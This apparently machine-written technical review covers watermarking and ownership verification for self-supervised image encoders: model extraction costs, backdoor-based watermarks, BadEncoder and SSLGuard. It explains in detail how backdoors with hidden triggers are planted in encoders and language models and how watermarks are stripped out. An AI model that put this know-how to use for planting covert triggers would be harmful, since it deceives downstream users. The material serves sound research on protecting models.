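# Watermarking pre-trained encoders: transfer learning, lost accuracy and proof of ownership

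## What an encoder is, how it is reused, and what its owner would have to prove

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding or representation. Inputs with similar content get similar embeddings, so a much smaller network can use the embeddings to perform many classification tasks. Training a good encoder takes a lot of data and computing, but copying one is easy. Owners have therefore looked for ways to hide a watermark in an encoder, so that they can recognise a copy even after someone else has built a product on it.

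Suppose a company trains an image encoder on a million unlabelled photographs. A second firm makes cameras for cars and wants them to read traffic signs. It runs a few thousand labelled pictures of signs through the encoder to get an embedding of each, then trains a small network to predict the sign from the embedding, such as stop, give way or speed limit 50. Sign reading is a downstream task, and the small network is a downstream classifier. The company that trained the encoder had no part in either and may not know they exist.

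Researchers often use traffic-sign recognition as a test. In *ArmSSL*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder without labels on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then built a classifier on it for GTSRB, a German collection of traffic signs. The classifier got 76.5% of the signs right, although CIFAR-10 has no category for signs.

### Training without labels

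Labelling a million photographs by hand is expensive. Self-supervised learning avoids this expense by making the training signal from the data itself. Its two main forms are contrastive and generative.

Contrastive training rests on the idea that two altered views of one picture should get similar embeddings, while views of different pictures should not. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, turned this into a recipe called SimCLR. It takes a batch of $N$ images and alters each one twice, by random cropping, colour changes and blur, which gives $2N$ views. The encoder $f$ turns view $i$ into an embedding $h_i$, and a small extra network, the projection head $g$, turns $h_i$ into a shorter vector $z_i$. For two views $i$ and $j$ of the same image, the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is

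$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The numerator contains the similarity of the matching pair, so the loss falls as the two views move together. The denominator sums the similarity of view $i$ to all $2N-1$ other views in the batch. All but one of those come from other images, so the loss also falls as those views move away from view $i$. Without the denominator, the encoder could minimize the loss by giving every image the same embedding.

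The temperature $\tau$ sets how much a gap in similarity counts. If a matching view has similarity 0.9 and a wrong one 0.4, the matching term is about 1.6 times the wrong one at $\tau = 1$ and about 150 times at $\tau = 0.1$. The fraction works like the probability of picking the right partner from all the candidates. A batch of 4,096 images has 8,191 candidates, so random guessing gives a loss of about 9, and good training brings the loss down towards zero.

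After training, Chen and colleagues discard the projection head and keep $f$. The embedding that users work with has 2,048 numbers in their standard network. Some later methods don't use the unrelated images. BYOL, as Cong, He and Zhang (2022) describe it in *SSLGuard*, trains one network to predict the output of a second, whose weights are a slowly updated moving average of the first network's weights.

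Generative training trains the network to produce data. The standard case is an auto-encoder, which pairs the encoder with a decoder that rebuilds the input from the embedding. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) cut each image into patches and hid 75% of them. The encoder processed only the visible patches, and a small decoder filled in the missing pixels. The loss was the mean squared difference between the rebuilt and true pixels in the hidden patches. The hidden share has to be that high because images are repetitive, and a network can fill small gaps from their surroundings without learning what the scene contains. Here too, the decoder is discarded after training. In language, BERT learns in much the same way by predicting hidden words, and the GPT models by predicting the next word.

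Some later methods combine the two forms. DINOv2, an image encoder from Meta, is trained both to match views of an image and to predict the features of hidden patches. *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources* (2026) covers DINOv2's method, masked reconstruction, and a variant that predicts the embedding of a missing region instead of its pixels.

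### Two forms of transfer

The camera firm can reuse the encoder in two ways. In frozen transfer, it keeps the encoder's weights fixed and trains only the downstream classifier. In full fine-tuning, it continues training all the weights, including the encoder's, on its pictures of signs. There are also compromises, such as *AdapterTune* (2026), which keeps the encoder frozen but trains small extra modules inside it together with the classifier.

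Neither frozen transfer nor fine-tuning is plainly better. Kaiming He and colleagues got 73.5% on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, by training a simple classifier on their frozen encoder, and 84.9% by fine-tuning the whole encoder. Their test images, however, resembled the training images. In the experiments in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), full fine-tuning was more accurate on data like the training set, 85.1% against 82.9% on average, but less accurate on data that differed from it, 59.3% against 66.2%. Frozen transfer has also become more competitive as encoders have improved. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, trained an image encoder with 7 billion parameters and set records in object detection and image segmentation without changing its weights afterwards.

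An owner therefore has to plan for both frozen transfer and full fine-tuning. Frozen transfer leaves a watermark in the encoder's weights unchanged, but puts a new classifier between the encoder and anyone querying the model. Full fine-tuning adds the classifier and also changes the weights that hold the watermark.

### Two ways to take an encoder

The simplest way to steal an encoder is to copy its weights. *SSL-WM* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2022) lists the likely routes as a cloud provider to whom the owner uploaded the encoder, a colluding administrator, or malware. If the owner has published the model, no break-in is needed. *SEW* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers a person who downloads an open model and then uses it in breach of its licence. In each case the copier has the exact weights and can prune them, fine-tune them or search them for a mark.

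Model extraction copies an encoder without access to its weights. Many owners sell access to their encoder as a service that returns an embedding for each image a customer sends. *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* (Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues, 2022) describes how an attacker can use such a service. The attacker sends in images, stores the embeddings, and trains another network until it gives nearly the same embeddings for the same images. This costs a small fraction of what the original training did. Embeddings make the attack easier than labels would, because the name of one traffic sign out of 43 carries at most about 5.4 bits of information, whereas an embedding may contain 2,048 numbers, all usable as training targets.

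Researchers disagree about how serious a threat extraction is. Qiu and colleagues leave it out of their tests, arguing that an attacker with that much suitable data and computing power would rather train a model independently. They were writing about classifiers, however. Cong and colleagues treat extraction as a central threat to encoders, and they note that the attacker's images need not resemble the ones the owner trained on. The disagreement matters for watermarking because an extracted copy contains none of the owner's weights, so any mark in it must have been carried over through the original model's outputs.

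### What a verifier gets to see

Suppose the owner now suspects the sign reader. What can be checked depends on access, and there are three levels.

An owner with access to the weights, which researchers call white-box access, can compare the suspect model with the original or look for a pattern planted in the weights. With embedding access, the owner can send images to the suspect model and see the embeddings it returns, as when a rival resells a stolen encoder as its own service. With classifier access, the owner can send images but see only the downstream classifier's output, which may be a full set of class probabilities or just the top label, such as "stop".

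Once a copy of the encoder is inside a product, its owner usually has only classifier access. The camera firm, which sells sign readings, has no reason to offer embeddings, and a thief has good reason to withhold them. Lv and colleagues assume that an owner will seldom see inside a suspect model. Jiang and colleagues, in *ArmSSL*, add that adapting the encoder to a new task can distort its embeddings and weaken the watermark, and that the owner usually does not know the task. For example, an owner who watermarked the encoder with photographs of dogs may have to test those photographs on a network that outputs only the names of road signs.

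### Triggers, backdoors, watermarks and fingerprints

Most watermarks for this situation adapt an attack that plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a secret pattern in the input called the trigger. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a classifier of American traffic signs that lost less than 1% accuracy on normal inputs but read a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it had the trigger, a yellow Post-it note, on it. When they retrained the network on Swedish signs, its accuracy still fell by 25% on average whenever the trigger was present. This persistence makes the attack more dangerous, but it also suggests that an owner's watermark could survive retraining.

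Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, made the idea precise. Let $f(x)$ be the correct label of input $x$, let $T$ be a secret set of trigger inputs, and let $T_L(x)$ be the wrong label that the owner has chosen for each of them. A model $\hat{M}$ has the backdoor if

$$\Pr_{x \notin T}[\hat{M}(x) \neq f(x)] \leq \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \Pr_{x \in T}[\hat{M}(x) \neq T_L(x)] \leq \varepsilon$$

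for some small $\varepsilon$. In words, it answers correctly almost everywhere, and on the trigger inputs it almost always gives the owner's wrong label. An encoder gives no labels, so its owner has to state the hidden behaviour in terms of embeddings instead, for example that all inputs with the trigger land close together.

A watermark is any secret behaviour or pattern that an owner puts into a model to recognise copies. A fingerprint serves the same purpose without changing the model. The owner looks for a trait the model already has, such as its particular mistakes on a chosen set of inputs, and checks whether the suspect model shares it. In *FIT-Print*, Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) consider fingerprints more practical because they cannot harm the model. In a survey, *Intellectual Property Protection for Deep Learning Model and Dataset Intelligence*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2024)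 say that watermarks allow more accurate verification.

### What the mark has to do

A watermark should not reduce accuracy. The owner of a classifier can check this by running the marked and unmarked versions on the same test images. The owner of an encoder can only test a few downstream tasks and hope that the results hold for the others.

The watermark should also survive frozen transfer, full fine-tuning, pruning (deleting weights that contribute little) and deliberate attempts to remove it. No watermark can survive everything, since an attacker can always discard the model and train a new one. Adi and colleagues therefore call a backdoor persistent if removing it, without knowing the trigger set, takes as long as making an equally accurate model from any other starting point.

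A mark should stay hidden, because an attacker who finds the trigger can train the response away or refuse inputs that carry it. The 2024 survey calls this property secrecy. It is easily confused with "undetectability", which Cong and colleagues use to mean that nobody can read the mark with the wrong key.

An ownership test should never produce a false positive, which would wrongly accuse the developer of an independently trained model of theft. This risk is harder to judge when the test can query only a classifier and not the encoder inside it. For example, a classifier trained to read signs may give the same answer to every strange test image simply because none of them look like signs, and this could be mistaken for a watermark.

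Finally, nobody should be able to forge proof of ownership. Adi and colleagues separate two kinds of cheating. In one, a person prepares a key in advance that happens to pass verification on models they have never seen. In the other, a person uses the public part of the real owner's key to pose as the owner. Registering the key with a trusted third party, who dates it, stops anyone from inventing a claim after the fact. But Shao and colleagues point out that it does not stop a cheat who registers early and chooses a test that many models would pass.

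These demands conflict more sharply for encoders than for classifiers, because an encoder's only output is the embedding, and every downstream task depends on it. For a watermark to be detectable through an unknown classifier, training has to move the embeddings of triggered inputs a long way, which can also move the embeddings of ordinary inputs. The most reliable way to get a recognisable answer from such a classifier is to map all triggered inputs to one tight cluster, since the classifier will tend to give the whole cluster the same label. But an attacker looking for the watermark would search for a tight cluster far from all other embeddings.

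Making a watermark more durable also makes it harder to protect from forgery. Neural networks generalise, so a model that still responds to the trigger after retraining may well respond to similar patterns. Qiu and colleagues call these patterns approximate keys. An attacker who reconstructs one can use it to remove the watermark by further training, and might present it as their own key.

Retraining weakens a watermark, so the owner has to choose how strong a response must be to count as proof. With a lower threshold, the owner will catch more altered copies but also accuse more innocent firms. An owner who can see only a sign reader's answers has to choose the threshold without knowing how an honestly built sign reader would have answered the same unusual pictures.

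## 2017 to 2021: watermarks made for classifiers, and why they did not carry over to encoders

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues introduced the first watermark for a deep neural network in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (2017). They hid a string of bits in the weights of one convolutional layer of an image classifier while training it. A convolutional layer holds a stack of small filters that slide across the image. The order of the filters doesn't matter to the network, so they averaged the filters into a vector $w$ of 576 numbers.

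The owner then draws a secret matrix $X$ at random, with one row for each bit of the message and one column for each entry of $w$. Bit $j$ of the message is 1 if $\sum_i X_{ji} w_i \geq 0$, and 0 otherwise. An unmarked network gives a random string, with about half the bits right. To make the string come out as the owner's message $b$, of length $T$, Uchida and colleagues added a term to the training loss:

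$$E(w) = E_0(w) + \lambda E_R(w), \qquad E_R(w) = -\sum_{j=1}^{T} \left( b_j \log y_j + (1-b_j) \log (1-y_j) \right)$$

Here $E_0$ is the ordinary classification loss, $\lambda$ scales the new term (the paper used 0.01), and $y_j = \sigma(\sum_i X_{ji} w_i)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The matrix stays fixed while training adjusts the weights until every row's sum has the right sign.

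With 256 hidden bits, the classifier's error rate on CIFAR-10 was 7.97%, against 8.04% without them. Uchida and colleagues attributed this to spare capacity, since a large network has many equally good settings of its weights and the extra loss term only steers training towards one that encodes the message. When they instead edited the weights of a network that was already trained, the error rate had risen to 10.57% by the time every bit could be read correctly.

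Uchida et al. (2017) read all 256 bits of their watermark correctly after fine-tuning, even when they trained a network on Caltech-101, a set of images of 101 kinds of object, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. They also deleted the smallest 65% of the weights in the watermarked layer without losing a bit. They had avoided the fully connected layers near the output because people often discard those when fine-tuning.

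This method needs no labels, so an owner could mark an encoder in the same way. But to verify the mark, the owner has to multiply $X$ by the suspect's weights, which a firm that sells sign readings doesn't hand over.

### Secret pictures with chosen labels

Adi and colleagues got around this by putting the mark in the classifier's answers. They collected 100 abstract pictures and gave each a random label from the classifier's list, such as "automobile". They then added two of these pictures to every training batch. The resulting CIFAR-10 classifier gave all 100 pictures their chosen labels, while an unmarked one matched only 7. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 93.81%, compared with 93.42% for the unmarked classifier.

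For a claim to count, the owner must first publish a cryptographic commitment to each picture and label, which works like a sealed envelope: nobody can see inside, and the owner can't change the contents later. In a dispute, the verifier opens the envelopes, checks that the chosen labels really are wrong, and sends the pictures to the suspect model $M$. The model counts as a copy if

$$\left| \{\, t \in T : M(t) \neq T_L(t) \,\} \right| \leq \varepsilon |T|$$

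so it must give the owner's label to all but a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the trigger set $T$. An unrelated ten-class model that guessed at random would match about 10 of the 100, so a near-perfect score is hard to explain away.

Model extraction defeats this kind of watermark, because a copy trained on the model's outputs for ordinary pictures learns nothing about the secret pictures. *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a model that takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and outputs "yes" if they add up to more than 1. Its watermark is to output "yes" whenever the second number is $-1$ as well. A copy trained on ordinary queries matches the original almost exactly on such queries, but when the second number is $-1$ its output never rises above 0.49, which means "no".

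They also found that marked and ordinary inputs tended to activate different neurons, so a copy could do without the watermark's share. Their remedy was to make the two kinds of input use the same features. Take some marked pictures, such as handwritten 1s with a small square added and the label 9, together with genuine 9s. At each layer the network represents picture $i$ as a vector $x_i$, and $y_i$ records which of the two groups it belongs to. The soft nearest neighbour loss measures how well separated the groups are:

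$$\mathrm{SNNL} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i} \log \frac{\sum_{j \neq i,\; y_j = y_i} e^{-\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2 / \tau}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-\lVert x_i - x_k \rVert^2 / \tau}}$$

The loss is close to 0 when each picture's near neighbours all come from its own group, and larger when the groups overlap. Training subtracts a multiple of this loss from the usual classification loss, so it rewards overlap. After extraction, the copies still gave the target label to 38.39% of marked inputs on average, compared with 5.77% for an ordinary backdoor. That was enough to claim ownership at 95% confidence with fewer than 100 queries. The method lowered accuracy by 0.81 percentage points on average.

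### How these marks held up on classifiers

The original experiments usually tried only a few attacks each. In *SoK*, Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) tested eleven schemes, including the three above, against a much larger collection of attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They counted an attack as successful if it pushed the mark below the detection threshold and lowered the model's accuracy by no more than five points.

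Most of the schemes had no usable threshold, so the study set one for each by testing 100 random keys on 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 models and choosing the level that an unmarked model would reach only 5% of the time. For the abstract pictures, the threshold was about 15% of the chosen labels, so a marked model can lose most of those labels and still pass.

None of the eleven schemes withstood every attack. No single attack removed every mark, but combinations of attacks did, and the stolen models stayed accurate. One new attack removes Uchida's mark with little effort. The mark's bits depend on the average filter, so the thief subtracts a fraction of that average from every filter, adds a little noise, and fine-tunes to recover the lost accuracy. This pushes the sums towards the opposite sign and corrupts the message, even though the thief never learns $X$.

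Later work has made removal harder. Qiu and colleagues trained their mark not to respond to approximate keys, and they credit this for its better resistance to attacks that reconstruct the trigger. Under plain fine-tuning at low learning rates, the mark's accuracy stayed above the model's accuracy on ordinary pictures. Higher rates removed more of the mark but also damaged the classifier. These results apply to a thief who keeps using the classifier for its original task and with its original labels, but someone who steals an encoder normally changes both.

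### A mark on class 9 meets a 43-class sign reader

Suppose an owner trains a ten-class CIFAR-10 classifier so that any picture with a white square in the corner comes out as class 9, which is "truck". The last layer holds one row of weights $u_k$ for each class. It multiplies each row by the embedding $h(x)$ of the picture and answers with the highest score:

$$\text{answer} = \arg\max_{k \in \{0, \dots, 9\}} u_k \cdot h(x)$$

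Training on the mark moves the embeddings of pictures with the square to where row $u_9$ gives the highest score. Suppose a thief cuts off the last layer, keeps the rest as an encoder and trains a new last layer on traffic signs, with rows $v_0$ to $v_{42}$. Under frozen transfer, $h(x)$ for a picture with the square is unchanged, but the new layer compares it with 43 rows learned from signs, so it can only answer with a sign, never "truck". Even if it outputs label 9, that label now stands for a road sign unrelated to the owner's choice. The ownership test fails although the encoder's weights are the same.

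A self-supervised encoder has no class labels. The owner could attach a temporary classifier, embed the watermark through it and then discard it, but the ownership test would still depend on that classifier's labels. The owner also could not choose a label that the thief will use, because the thief picks the task afterwards.

Adi and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They wrote that a change in the number of classes would "probably break" their method, so they saved the original output layer and put it back before testing a model that had moved to a new task. Hengrui Jia and colleagues also replaced the output layer when they tested their mark on a classifier moved from German to American traffic signs. This works in a laboratory, but in a dispute the owner would need at least the suspect's embeddings to feed into the old layer, which classifier access doesn't provide.

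Part of the mark does carry over. The embeddings of pictures with the square should still be close together, so the sign classifier will probably give most of them the same label. But the owner can't predict which label, so this agreement is much weaker evidence than 100 matches with a sealed list. Adi's abstract pictures would not show even this pattern, because their random labels spread them across all ten classes.

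### What full fine-tuning does to a hidden behaviour

So far the thief has left the encoder frozen. If the thief fine-tunes it as well, the training data contain road signs and no white squares, and nothing in the loss asks the network to forget the mark. The weights still move, however. Let $r$ be the strength of the network's response to the trigger, $L$ the loss on a batch of signs, and $\eta$ the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. One step of training changes the response by roughly

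$$\Delta r \approx -\eta \, \nabla r \cdot \nabla L$$

The dot product is large when the weights that matter for the trigger also matter for reading signs, and zero when the two sets of weights don't overlap. Real networks fall in between, so the mark drifts slightly at each step, and the drift can become large over a few thousand steps or with a high learning rate. Weight decay, a common setting, also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, including those not used for reading road signs.

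Adi and colleagues' results fit this picture. When they fine-tuned an ImageNet classifier on ImageNet again, all 100 secret pictures kept their labels. Moving a classifier to a new task did more damage, even with the old output layer put back:

| Original task | New task | Secret pictures still giving the chosen label |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 (similar animals and vehicles) | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | 62% |
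| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 24% |

These scores are all far above chance, since ImageNet has 1,000 labels, but they would still fail Adi's own rule unless the owner allowed a great many misses. Marks included from the start of training held up at least as well as marks added to a finished model, and on CIFAR-100 the added marks faded badly once the output layer was reset and every layer retrained. A mark added to an encoder after training would probably be more fragile too.

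The evidence on entanglement is harder to interpret. When every layer was fine-tuned from German to American traffic signs, higher learning rates began to weaken the entangled mark, but the useful pre-trained knowledge disappeared before the mark did. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026) suggests the opposite for contrastive encoders. It compares four ways of planting a mark through altered training images, after fine-tuning from CIFAR-10 to STL-10 and to ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet.

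The CTRL mark did not last, and the SSL-Backdoor mark left a trace only in the class probabilities. The BLTO and NA marks held up best. The proposed explanation is that fine-tuning keeps mark features that are less entangled with the original data. If that is right, sharing features with the original data helps a mark survive extraction but makes it more vulnerable to retraining on a new task, so an owner worried about both has to compromise.

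Recent results from larger models are mostly encouraging for model owners. In *R-CoT* (2026), a trigger word makes a language model produce a redundant chain of reasoning, and the detection rate stayed at 95% or higher after a round of fine-tuning on mathematics problems. *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) covers models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Confidence in the mark stayed close to 100% while the model learned a different set of tasks.

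*Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (2026) reports that, with an effective watermark share of 3.3%, the mark in the language model Pythia became undetectable after more than one pass through a different dataset, while the mark in another model, Qwen, survived every attack. Doubling the share made the mark detectable in every combination of model, dataset and attack.

These models produce the same kind of output after fine-tuning, such as words from a language model or movements from a robot controller, so the owner can look for the same response as before. The results are good evidence that hidden behaviour can outlast retraining, but they don't help an owner who has to recognise that behaviour through a new set of labels.

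### BadEncoder: a backdoor that reaches the new classifier

An attack paper came closest to solving that problem. Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, wanted to plant a backdoor in an encoder so that classifiers built on it by other people would inherit it. They start from a clean encoder $f$ and train a modified one, $f'$, using a trigger $e$, a set $D$ of unlabelled images, and a reference image $r$ that shows the class they want the trigger to produce, such as a priority road sign. With $s$ for cosine similarity and $x \oplus e$ for an image with the trigger added, the three losses for a single target are

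$$L_0 = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} s\big(f'(x \oplus e), f'(r)\big), \quad L_1 = -s\big(f'(r), f(r)\big), \quad L_2 = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} s\big(f'(x), f(x)\big)$$

Minimising $L_0$ moves every triggered image next to the reference image. $L_1$ keeps the reference image where the clean encoder had it, so that a later classifier will still recognise it as a priority sign, and $L_2$ does the same for ordinary images to protect accuracy. Without $L_2$, accuracy on STL-10 fell from 76% to 50%.

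BadEncoder (2021) showed that a mark planted in an encoder, in this case a backdoor, can carry over to a classifier that someone else builds on it. In one experiment, the encoder was trained on CIFAR-10 and then kept fixed while a classifier for 43 types of road sign was trained on top of it. The classifier labelled 98.64% of images containing the trigger as priority signs, compared with 2.79% when it was built on a clean encoder. Its accuracy on ordinary images did not drop.

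To use this as a watermark, however, the owner would have to guess the thief's task, pick a class in it and find a picture of that class which the thief's classifier will recognise. The watermark can fail on the last condition alone. With three truck photographs each used separately as the reference image, the trigger produced "truck" 99.73%, 11.64% and 0.23% of the time, because the classifier misread the second and third photographs. Using all three together raised the rate to about 99%. Jinyuan Jia and colleagues also planted triggers for three tasks at once, with success rates of 93% to 100%, but an owner can't cover every possible task.

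If the thief builds a fruit sorter instead, the encoder still maps the triggered images close to the priority sign, and the sorter will tend to give them all the same fruit label it gives a priority sign. Nobody can predict which fruit that will be, so Lv and colleagues later tested whether the labels matched instead of choosing the label themselves.

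## The first encoder watermarks of 2022, read from the embeddings

In 2022 two research groups published watermarks designed for encoders. Both watermarks need access to the embeddings. Each group began by trying to steal encoders, to find out how much of an encoder an attacker can copy through a service that returns embeddings.

### The price of a copy

Cong and colleagues downloaded three public encoders, all ResNet-50s (a common 50-layer image network) trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million pictures. One used SimCLR, one BYOL and one MoCo v2, another contrastive method. The researchers extracted a copy of each by querying it with 50,000 unlabelled STL-10 pictures and training the copy to match its embeddings by cosine similarity. A copy of the BYOL encoder, built on the larger ResNet-101, reached 94.4% accuracy on STL-10 and 80.5% on CIFAR-10 under frozen transfer, compared with 94.8% and 85.5%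 for the original.

Cong and colleagues also worked out what each side would pay at cloud prices:

| Encoder | Training the original | Copying it with a ResNet-50 | Copying it with a ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | $1,920.00 | $66.67 | $74.50 |
| MoCo v2 | $4,206.08 | $66.55 | $74.37 |
| BYOL | $5,713.92 | $64.28 | $72.49 |

The price of each copy includes $50 for 50,000 queries at $1 per thousand, and the rest is for renting one graphics processor for roughly five to eight hours. The training column covers a single successful run, without data collection or failed attempts, so the real gap between training and copying costs is probably wider.

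The accuracy of a stolen copy depends on which pictures the thief uses as queries. A copy of the SimCLR encoder scored 75.9% on STL-10 when the queries were STL-10 pictures, but only 53.8% when they were German traffic signs. Thieves who already know their downstream task can therefore pick queries to suit it.

Dziedzic and colleagues ran similar attacks and found that the quality of a copy depends on how hard the task is. They copied an ImageNet encoder with 250,000 queries, about a fifth of the size of its training set. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the copy scored 90.2% and the original 91.9%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the copy scored 57.0% and the original 71.5%. Embeddings also helped an attacker more than labels did. A copy of a CIFAR-10 encoder reached 75.5% accuracy when trained on the encoder's embeddings, and 66.9% when trained on the labels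 of a classifier built on the encoder.

### SSLGuard: a secret direction in place of a secret label

Cong and colleagues tied the trigger to a chosen direction in vector space instead of a label. Their scheme, SSLGuard, takes a trained encoder and produces a watermarked version and a secret key. The key consists of a random vector $s$ of 256 numbers, a set $V$ of verification images, and a decoder $G$, a small three-layer network that maps a 2,048-number embedding to a 256-number vector.

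To make the verification pictures, the owner takes 100 private photographs and covers 35% of each with a trigger pattern $T$. A mask $M$, which is 1 where the pattern goes and 0 elsewhere, sets the position:

$$x_v = (1 - M) \circ x + M \circ T$$

The symbol $\circ$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The trigger begins as random noise, and training then adjusts it along with everything else.

For any encoder $E$, let $c_E(x) = \cos(G(E(x)), s)$. This is the cosine similarity between the secret vector and what the decoder makes of picture $x$. The owner wants it close to 1 for verification pictures on the marked encoder or a copy, and close to 0 in every other case. Cong and colleagues use three losses to get there:

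$$L_{\text{corr}}(V, E) = -\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{x \in V} c_E(x), \qquad L_{\text{uncorr}}(D, E) = \left(\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} c_E(x)\right)^2$$

$$L_{\text{match}}(D, E', E'') = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \cos\big(E'(x), E''(x)\big)$$

The correlated loss $L_{\text{corr}}$ falls as the decoded vectors become more aligned with $s$. The uncorrelated loss $L_{\text{uncorr}}$ is smallest when their average similarity to $s$ is zero. The matching loss $L_{\text{match}}$ falls as two encoders give more similar embeddings for the same images.

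Training involves three encoders: the clean original $F$, the marked version $F_*$, and a shadow encoder $F_s$ that stands in for a thief's copy. With $D$ for a set of ordinary pictures, each round of training has three steps:

1. Update the shadow encoder to imitate the marked one on ordinary pictures, by lowering $L_{\text{match}}(D, F_*, F_s)$. This rehearses the theft, and like a real thief's queries it includes no triggered pictures.
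2. Update the trigger and the decoder so that the decoder finds $s$ in triggered pictures on both the marked and the shadow encoder, using $L_{\text{corr}}(V, F_*) + L_{\text{corr}}(V, F_s)$. Uncorrelated losses keep it from finding $s$ in triggered pictures on the clean encoder, or in ordinary pictures on any of the three.
3. Update the marked encoder with $L_{\text{match}}(D, F, F_*) + L_{\text{uncorr}}(D, F_*) + L_{\text{corr}}(V, F_*)$. The matching term keeps its embeddings of ordinary pictures close to the original's, which protects downstream accuracy.

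The shadow encoder isn't used in step 3, so it affects the marked encoder only through the trigger and the decoder. In effect, step 2 searches for a pattern that a copy still responds to even though the copy was never trained on it.

To test a suspect encoder $E$, the owner sends it the verification pictures, decodes the embeddings, and computes the watermark rate, the share of pictures whose decoded vector is close enough to $s$:

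$$\mathrm{WR} = \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{x \in V} \mathbb{1}\big[c_E(x) > 0.5\big]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The owner declares the suspect a copy if the watermark rate is also above 0.5, so one threshold applies to each picture and another to the whole set.

### Why 0.5 looks safe, and where the argument stops

The cut-off of 0.5 for a single picture rests on a fact about spaces with many dimensions, which is that two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. Suppose two vectors point in independent random directions in $n$ dimensions. Turn the space so that one of them lies along the first axis. The cosine of the angle $\theta$ between them is then the first coordinate $u_1$ of the other vector, scaled to length 1. The squares of its $n$ coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate differs from the rest, so each square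 averages $1/n$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos^2\theta] = \mathbb{E}[u_1^2] = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{standard deviation of } \cos\theta = \frac{1}{\sqrt{256}} = \frac{1}{16} = 0.0625$$

The average cosine is zero, so 0.5 is eight standard deviations out, and the chance that a random 256-dimensional vector gets that close to $s$ is about $6 \times 10^{-18}$. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) proved in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* that the chance of the angle between two random vectors in $n$ dimensions differing from 90° by at least $\varepsilon$ is at most $K\sqrt{n}\,(\cos\varepsilon)^{n-2}$ for some constant $K$. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60°, so $\varepsilon$ is 30°, and for $n = 256$ the factor $(\cos\varepsilon)^{n-2}$ is about $10^{-16}$.

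The theorem assumes that the vectors are independent and spread evenly over all directions, but a trained decoder's outputs may be neither. The owner trained $G$ to produce vectors near $s$, so its outputs may also lean towards $s$ on an unfamiliar encoder. For example, a constant term in its last layer that pointed towards $s$ would raise the cosine for every picture. The uncorrelated loss discourages this, but only for the three encoders used in training, and it controls only the average similarity, so large positive and negative values can cancel out. The 100 verification pictures are also not independent trials, because they share a trigger that fills a third of the image. If the decoder's output for one of them is wrongly close to $s$ on an innocent encoder, its outputs for others probably will be too.

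An owner therefore can't quote $10^{-18}$ as the chance of a false positive, and experiments have to justify the threshold. The watermark rate was 1.00 on all three marked encoders and 0.00 on the three clean ones, but the clean result is weaker evidence because those encoders also served as negative examples in training. Cong and colleagues ran a better check by testing each key on the two encoders marked with the other keys. All six combinations gave 0.00, and none of those encoders had been used to train the key being tested. The researchers did not test a key on a second encoder trained independently by the same method on the same data, which is the innocent encoder most likely to resemble the owner's.

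### Stealing the marked encoder

Cong and colleagues then extracted copies of the marked encoders and measured the watermark rate on each copy. They also repeated one theft on encoders that they had marked without using a shadow encoder:

| Theft | SimCLR | MoCo v2 | BYOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 copy, same STL-10 pictures as the rehearsal | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-101 copy, same pictures as the rehearsal | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
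| ResNet-50 copy, 50,000 other STL-10 pictures | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-50 copy, mark made without a shadow encoder | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The last row is the strongest evidence for the design. Without the rehearsal, the watermark disappears completely, while the copied BYOL encoder still scores 94.5% on STL-10. Extraction had affected ordinary backdoors in classifiers in much the same way.

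The successful thefts closely resembled the simulated one, though. The shadow encoder was a ResNet-50 trained on STL-10 with cosine similarity, and every theft in the table also used cosine similarity and STL-10 pictures. Two of the three used exactly the same pictures as the shadow encoder. Cong and colleagues chose these settings because they produce the best copies, which is reasonable, since an owner has most to lose from a good copy. But their own attacks had also used CIFAR-10 pictures and traffic signs as queries, and they did not test whether the watermark carries over to copies made that way.

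### Attempts to scrub the mark out

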